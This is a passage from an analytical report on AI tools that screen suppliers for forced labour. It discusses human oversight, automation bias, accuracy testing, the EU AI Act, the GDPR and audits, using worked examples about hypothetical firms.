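The case for a presumption of forced labour is that the government has limited access to the evidence. American officials cannot freely inspect factories in Xinjiang, and workers there cannot safely speak to them. If the government had to prove forced labour at each factory, it would find it hardest to act against the region with the tightest restrictions. The eight lawmakers made this argument in September, writing that the lack of independent and trustworthy audits in China confirms the need for the presumption. The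 American rule on North Korean workers has the same rationale.

The presumption also gives companies a reason to trace their materials. An importer chooses its suppliers and can require record-keeping in their contracts, whereas a customs officer first sees the goods at the port. If forced labour is common in a region, the presumption also leads to fewer mistakes for each correct decision.

Importers cannot freely inspect factories in Xinjiang. If no trustworthy audit is possible there, clear and convincing evidence that the workers are free will be almost impossible to obtain, and the rebuttable presumption of forced labour becomes a ban in practice. Supporters may be content with that, since they want companies to stop buying from the region, but it harms any honest producers there and their workers.

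The problem is less severe for goods that only might contain Xinjiang material, because the importer does not have to prove anything about working conditions if it can show that the material came from elsewhere. Invoices, batch records and isotopic tests can all help to show, for example, that cotton grew in India.

The presumption covers everything a listed company makes, wherever its materials come from, so in practice the company can regain access only by getting off the list. Ninestar's due-process objection, that the government gives no reasons, is therefore strongest for listed companies outside Xinjiang that deny any part in labour transfers.

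The government has a serious reason to be cautious, since a detailed explanation could identify a worker or informant whom the Chinese authorities might punish. American courts have also long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Neither point prevents the task force from telling a company which factory, years and type of conduct the allegation concerns, while keeping its sources secret. That would be enough for Velmar Textiles to show that the factory belongs to someone else.

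## Human oversight and checks on accuracy

Most rules for automated decisions rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime depends on, and examines the conditions a reviewer must meet for that oversight to be real. If Kestrel Bay's reviewer approves every flag, the retailer is no better protected against error than if it used the tool alone.

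### What makes a review meaningful

A review is meaningful if the reviewer has the evidence behind a flag, the competence and enough time to judge it, and the authority to reject it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a similar test. It counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the decisions, and adds that the reviewer's aims must fit the role. The law firm DLA Piper also lists independence as a condition.

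When these conditions are missing, review turns into routine approval. The EDPS gives the example of Polish job centres, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had too many cases and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automatically generated welfare debts and could stop wrong ones, but their targets rewarded the number of notices they sent.

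Suppose Kestrel Bay has one reviewer, who receives 500 flags a week and sees only each supplier's name, risk category and score. A 40-hour week leaves less than five minutes per flag. If a proper inquiry takes two hours, as in the earlier example, the reviewer can finish only 20 a week. More time would not solve this, because a reviewer who can't open the news story can't tell which of Tarsin Group's mills it concerns. Authority to reject flags would help little, since any rejection would be a guess. If one flag in seven is right, rejecting half at random would discard about half of the real cases, and still only about one in seven of the remaining flags would be right.

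Kestrel Bay could hire 24 more reviewers and give them all access to the sources. It would be cheaper to have the current reviewer investigate the 20 most serious flags each week, mark the other 480 "not reviewed", and bar anyone from acting against a supplier on an unreviewed flag. Some real cases would then wait a long time, but the company would know which flags had not been reviewed.

### How often people accept wrong advice

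Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports, a task similar to supplier monitoring. The figures were presented as extracted by an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Someone reviewing flagged suppliers might similarly notice a misspelt name but overlook that a supplier's high score comes entirely from its country's rating.

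Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. This suggests that reviewers of a monitoring tool's flags will lean towards accepting them if accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a written reason. Requiring a reason for either decision would remove that bias.

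These participants were online workers, and specialists may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work.

The bias did not disappear, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The study reports these 38 as a bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 assessments include some in which the advice was right, so the rate among those with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these errors more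 frequent, but it made them larger.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public both did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. A reviewer who did the same would dismiss real cases of abuse. Commercial interests could add to the problem. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed an AI's advice equally often whether or not it was designed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer at Kestrel Bay may likewise find it easier to reject a flag on the retailer's cheapest mill.

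The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A company therefore cannot assume that a published rate holds for its supply-chain reviewers and has to measure its own. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests planting errors among the real cases. Each quarter, Kestrel Bay could add 40 old flags to the reviewer's queue, 20 that proved right and 20 that proved wrong. A reviewer who approves 18 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones can barely tell them apart. The checklist also recommends a maximum workload per shift, a second independent reviewer for decisions with serious consequences, and occasional tests of how reviewers decide without the software.

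The EDPS also warns that a system needing frequent human correction should not be used until its developers have fixed it. A tool that is wrong about six flags in seven would fail that standard unless each flag did no more than start an inquiry.

### Safeguards and the errors they catch

Even a good reviewer can only work with what the tool stores. Provenance records let the reviewer go back to the source and catch flags that rest on the wrong firm, an old page or a misread sentence. In the Chinese web network described earlier, Fukada and Mizuno stored the search query, retrieval time, page title, snippet text, web address and, where available, publication date. A monitoring tool should also keep a copy of the page, since the mill may later change or delete it. Provenance can't show that a source is truthful, and if a news story about Tarsin were false, the records would still lead the reviewer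 to it.

Separate labels for recorded and inferred links stop people from mistaking an estimate for a documented link. On a map, the tool could draw inferred links as dotted lines. The labels also have to stay with the data when someone exports it, because a buyer who receives a spreadsheet headed "suppliers of Velmar" will not otherwise know that a model inferred half of them.

Stating the uncertainty of a score prevents a similar mistake. Tarsin's 0.6 looks like a better-than-even chance, but the corrected probability in the earlier example was about 3%. The provider can test its probabilities by checking a sample of links it rated at 0.6, about 60% of which should be real. An explanation is not a substitute for stating the uncertainty. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. The clinicians' accuracy fell significantly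 when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

A second source catches false allegations only if it is independent. Suppose each of two sources wrongly accuses one honest mill in 20. If they work separately, both will accuse only one honest mill in 400. If the second copies the first, the rate stays at one in 20, however many other websites repeat the story. Software that counts mentions would count ten copies as ten pieces of evidence, so it needs to group articles that come from the same original report.

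Some errors are obvious only to the supplier. Velmar Textiles could show within a day that the court judgment on its record belongs to the other Velmar, but it needs to see the allegation, the site and period it refers to, and the link the tool has drawn. It also needs a deadline it can meet and a decision by someone other than the person who approved the flag. The company using the tool should not treat silence as an admission, since a small mill may never have received the message, and it should not accept a denial without checking it.

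Workers can correct the supplier's account and report abuse that the tool never flagged. In the Malaysian case, ATA's workers complained two years before Dyson acted. A complaint channel is safer if workers can reach it away from the mill and in their own language, and if a union or another body they trust helps to run it. Eller and Duval say that Ulula combines its phone surveys with a complaints system and randomizes the survey's order to make coaching harder. They also note that the EU's due-diligence directive requires companies to protect the people they consult from retaliation. A complaint line that only feeds a risk score would expose workers to the danger of reporting without any prospect of getting their passports back.

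Graded responses limit the damage when all other checks fail. In *Why we need critical analysis and a human rights-centred approach*, written for the Global Business Initiative on Human Rights, a business-led non-profit, Dodd (2025) warns that companies using AI tools may be tempted to "clean" their supply chains by dropping flagged suppliers instead of using their influence to fix the problem. Dodd advises treating a tool's output as a starting point for human analysis. For Tarsin, the steps might be as follows.

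| What Kestrel Bay knows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A model has inferred a link to Tarsin | Ask Orrin for its cloth and yarn invoices, without accusing Tarsin |
| Invoices confirm the link, and one news story alleges abuse | Identify the mill and arrange confidential interviews |
| Independent evidence confirms that managers hold passports | Agree on their return, compensation and a date for a further check |
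| Tarsin refuses or breaks the agreement | Have Orrin and Velmar hold back new orders, with notice |
| Pressure has failed, and leaving would do less harm than staying | End the use of Tarsin's yarn and help the affected workers |

Urgent danger justifies skipping steps. If workers are locked in a burning building, nobody should wait for invoices.

Providers should date each correction and list everyone who received the incorrect record. Suppose a provider separates the two Velmars on 3 March, but 40 retailers downloaded the old record in February. Unless the provider tells all 40, Velmar Textiles may keep losing orders over a mistake the provider has already corrected. The provider should keep the old entry, marked as withdrawn, so that its software does not find the same court record next month and merge the two firms again. A dated entry also lets Kestrel Bay identify which past decisions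 relied on the error.

### Testing a tool with two samples

Take a tool that has screened 10,000 suppliers and flagged 1,000 of them. To estimate its precision, investigators pick 200 flags at random and look into each one. They confirm 60, or 30%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.064,

so the tool's true precision is probably between about 24% and 36%. The selection has to be random. If the provider picked 200 cases for the test, or included only flags that customers had chosen to pursue, the result could be much too high.

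The investigators then pick 300 of the 9,000 unflagged suppliers at random and find no violations. This does not mean that there are none. If 1% of the unflagged suppliers were violators, the chance of drawing 300 without including any would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The missed share is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single violation in the sample would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

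Either sample can be misleading on its own. A tool that flagged only five known violators would have perfect precision but might miss all the others. If it flagged nearly every supplier, few violators would remain unflagged, but its flags would be useless. Together, the two samples give a rough lower bound on recall. The tool has found about 300 violators (30% of 1,000 flagged suppliers) and missed at most about 90 (1% of 9,000 unflagged suppliers), so its recall is at least about 300 / 390, or 77%.

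The same results would be far less reassuring for a larger database. If the tool had flagged 1,000 out of 100,000 suppliers, 1% of the unflagged suppliers would be 990, and recall could be as low as 23%. A provider that reports "fewer than 1% missed" should therefore also say how many suppliers it screened.

An average can hide large differences between kinds of flag. Suppose 120 of the 200 flags rested entirely on recorded links and 80 on at least one inferred link. If the investigators confirmed 54 of the first group and 6 of the second, precision would be 45% and 7.5% respectively. Investigators should also record separately whether the supplier link exists and whether the abuse took place.

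These figures assume that the investigations are reliable. If investigators recognise only half of the abuse they encounter, finding none among 300 suppliers puts the missed share below about 2%, not 1%. The 60 confirmed flags would also understate the tool's precision. A quick search of the databases the tool already uses would not be a valid test, because it would repeat the tool's blind spots. The investigators need site visits or confidential interviews, and they should not know which suppliers the tool flagged. Mixing the 200 and the 300 into a single list, without scores, would keep automation bias out of the test.

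Five hundred such investigations could cost more than the software. Several buyers could share the expense, and a company could start with a smaller sample if it accepted a wider margin of error. Checking 50 flags at the same precision would give a margin of about 13 percentage points, still narrow enough to tell a tool that is usually right from one that is usually wrong.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

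The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk. Developers must state how accurate these systems are and design them for human oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the explicit mention of automation bias in the oversight rules. These duties would be valuable in supplier monitoring, but they probably do not cover most of the tools used for it.

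An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its purpose is on a fixed list of uses in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. General supplier screening is not on the list. Several entries apply only to systems that evaluate natural persons (human beings). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that those entries do not cover a tool intended only to assess companies. Scoring Tarsin Spinning Ltd would therefore not make a tool high-risk.

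The position is less clear where a supplier is a person. The guidelines count sole traders as natural persons, who could include a coffee farmer or a woman who sews buttons at home. But they treat a credit-scoring tool that uses only the business data of a small firm's owner as not evaluating a natural person. The tool's purpose would also have to match a listed use. An employer's system for monitoring the behaviour of named workers could well match the employment category. Customs tools for choosing shipments mostly fall outside the policing category, because the Act's preamble excludes systems meant for the administrative work of customs authorities.

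In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the European Commission explains that human oversight is a duty for high-risk AI systems and that adding a reviewer does not remove a system from that category. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the amendment to July 2026.

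### What data-protection law gives to named people

Supplier records often name owners, directors and supervisors, and tools that search social media also collect posts by workers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects these people but not companies. Velmar Textiles Ltd could not use it to correct its own record, but its owner could if the record linked the owner's name to the wrong judgment.

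The owner can ask to see the data and have errors corrected. Article 19 of the GDPR then requires whoever holds the data to tell every recipient about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Companies lack this kind of protection. The owner does not need to live in Europe if the provider is established there, as Prewave is in Austria.

The GDPR also restricts what a tool may collect. It gives special protection to information about trade-union membership, and a private firm generally needs specific legal authorisation to handle data on criminal convictions. A provider that gathers workers' posts must normally inform the workers, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

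Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation document, "solely" means without meaningful human intervention, so the rule still covers a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps. Under the Dutch regulator's final guidance of July 2025, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm ignored, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

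The rule can apply to the provider as well as the buyer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a coffee farmer might be able to challenge a provider whose score led an importer to stop buying. Most suppliers are companies, though, and have no such right. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), which brings together data-protection authorities, supports timely human review of automated decisions, but its resolution also concerns individuals.

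### What international and civil-society guidance recommends

The OECD's 2018 due-diligence guidance, which is not specific to software, recommends consulting affected people throughout the process, including on what action to take. The UN Guiding Principles, which are also general, say that companies should draw on feedback from those people when checking whether their measures work. They also say that complaint systems should be accessible, predictable, fair and trusted by the people they are meant for.

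Newer guidance deals with the tools themselves. Dodd, drawing on a report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, argues that companies should carry out human-rights due diligence on the software they use for due diligence, asking why they need the tool, what data and methods it uses, and how they will respond to its results. For public authorities that read companies' reports, *AI in human rights due diligence reporting monitoring* recommends central registries, machine-readable formats and human supervision of any AI assessment.

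Regulators have written little about the tools. Eller and Duval found only two relevant official documents, both German. One is a 2024 paper on standards, audits and certificates, and the other is a 2025 practical guide to software. They expect the European Commission to cover digital tools in guidelines due by 26 January 2027. Until then, a retailer choosing a tool for EU due diligence has no official benchmark for its accuracy. None of the rules or guidance above requires a provider of company-only screening to publish its precision or recall.

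### Who could audit the providers

A public authority would be the strongest auditor, because it could demand records. The bodies that will enforce the EU directive will supervise the companies that use the tools, so they could ask Kestrel Bay how it tested its software even without direct power over the provider. Universities could run the sampling tests, and unions and NGOs could help investigate sites. A central fund should pay the auditors and assign them at random, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

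Eller and Duval report that Prewave works with a large law firm that issues opinions on whether Prewave's platform complies with the relevant laws. These opinions may help a customer's legal department, but they do not measure how many of the platform's flags are correct.

An audit needs both public and confidential disclosure. The provider could publish its sources and their coverage by country, how long it counts old evidence, the results of its sampling tests with the underlying numbers, and how many corrections it made and how quickly. The auditor would also need confidential access to the weights, the model versions, the correction log, complaints from suppliers, and a complete list of flagged and unflagged suppliers to sample from. The EDPS checklist calls for independent audits and suggests examining a set share of decision records, such as 10%, including both positive and negative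 outcomes. This would show whether reviewers did their job, but fieldwork is needed to check whether their conclusions were right.

The EU's 2024 regulation on ESG ratings is a partial model for overseeing supplier monitoring. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises the rating providers, which must disclose information about their methods. A similar rule for supplier monitoring would also need to require accuracy tests. These make more sense for a claim that workers' passports were withheld than for an overall sustainability grade.

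### Objections to these checks

Answering buyers' queries could be a heavy burden for small suppliers. If Tarsin has 30 customers and each sends a different form about the same flag, the mill could need weeks to answer them. A shared file would reduce this work if the provider passed one reply to every user, at no charge to the mill. Buyers should also confirm that a link exists before they ask a supplier to defend itself. They should pay for random checks of the 300 unflagged suppliers, since most of these will have done nothing wrong. Prewave claims that its automation cuts companies' workload by a factor of 40 compared with questionnaires. If that is roughly right, buyers can use some of the time saved to check the results.

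Providers will object that disclosure exposes trade secrets and helps suppliers manipulate their scores. Both concerns are reasonable for the model's exact weights, and a confidential audit would address them. Error rates reveal very little about how a model works, and a flagged mill needs only the facts that the tool has linked to it, not the formula. Some secrecy also protects suppliers. Fukada and Mizuno warn that detailed supply maps could help competitors or be used for economic coercion or sanctions evasion, which is a good argument against publishing every link.

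The danger to sources is harder to resolve. If only 20 of Tarsin's 400 workers have lost their passports, describing one worker's case could reveal to the managers who it is. The company can disclose the type of abuse and the approximate period but withhold names, quotations and job details, and an independent reviewer can examine the full testimony. Sometimes even that would be too risky, and the mill can't answer properly. The buyer should then look for other evidence before imposing a penalty. When workers face serious danger, their safety should come before the mill's right to reply immediately.

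Early notice can also tip off a violator, which gives Kestrel Bay another reason to gather evidence before telling Tarsin's managers about the complaint. It should still notify the mill before taking any action that would cost the mill business. It should also limit the delay, perhaps to 30 days unless a second person approves an extension, because otherwise an ongoing investigation could become a reason never to tell the supplier. Kestrel Bay can usually ask about the supply link right away, since Orrin can show where its cloth comes from without learning what anyone suspects.
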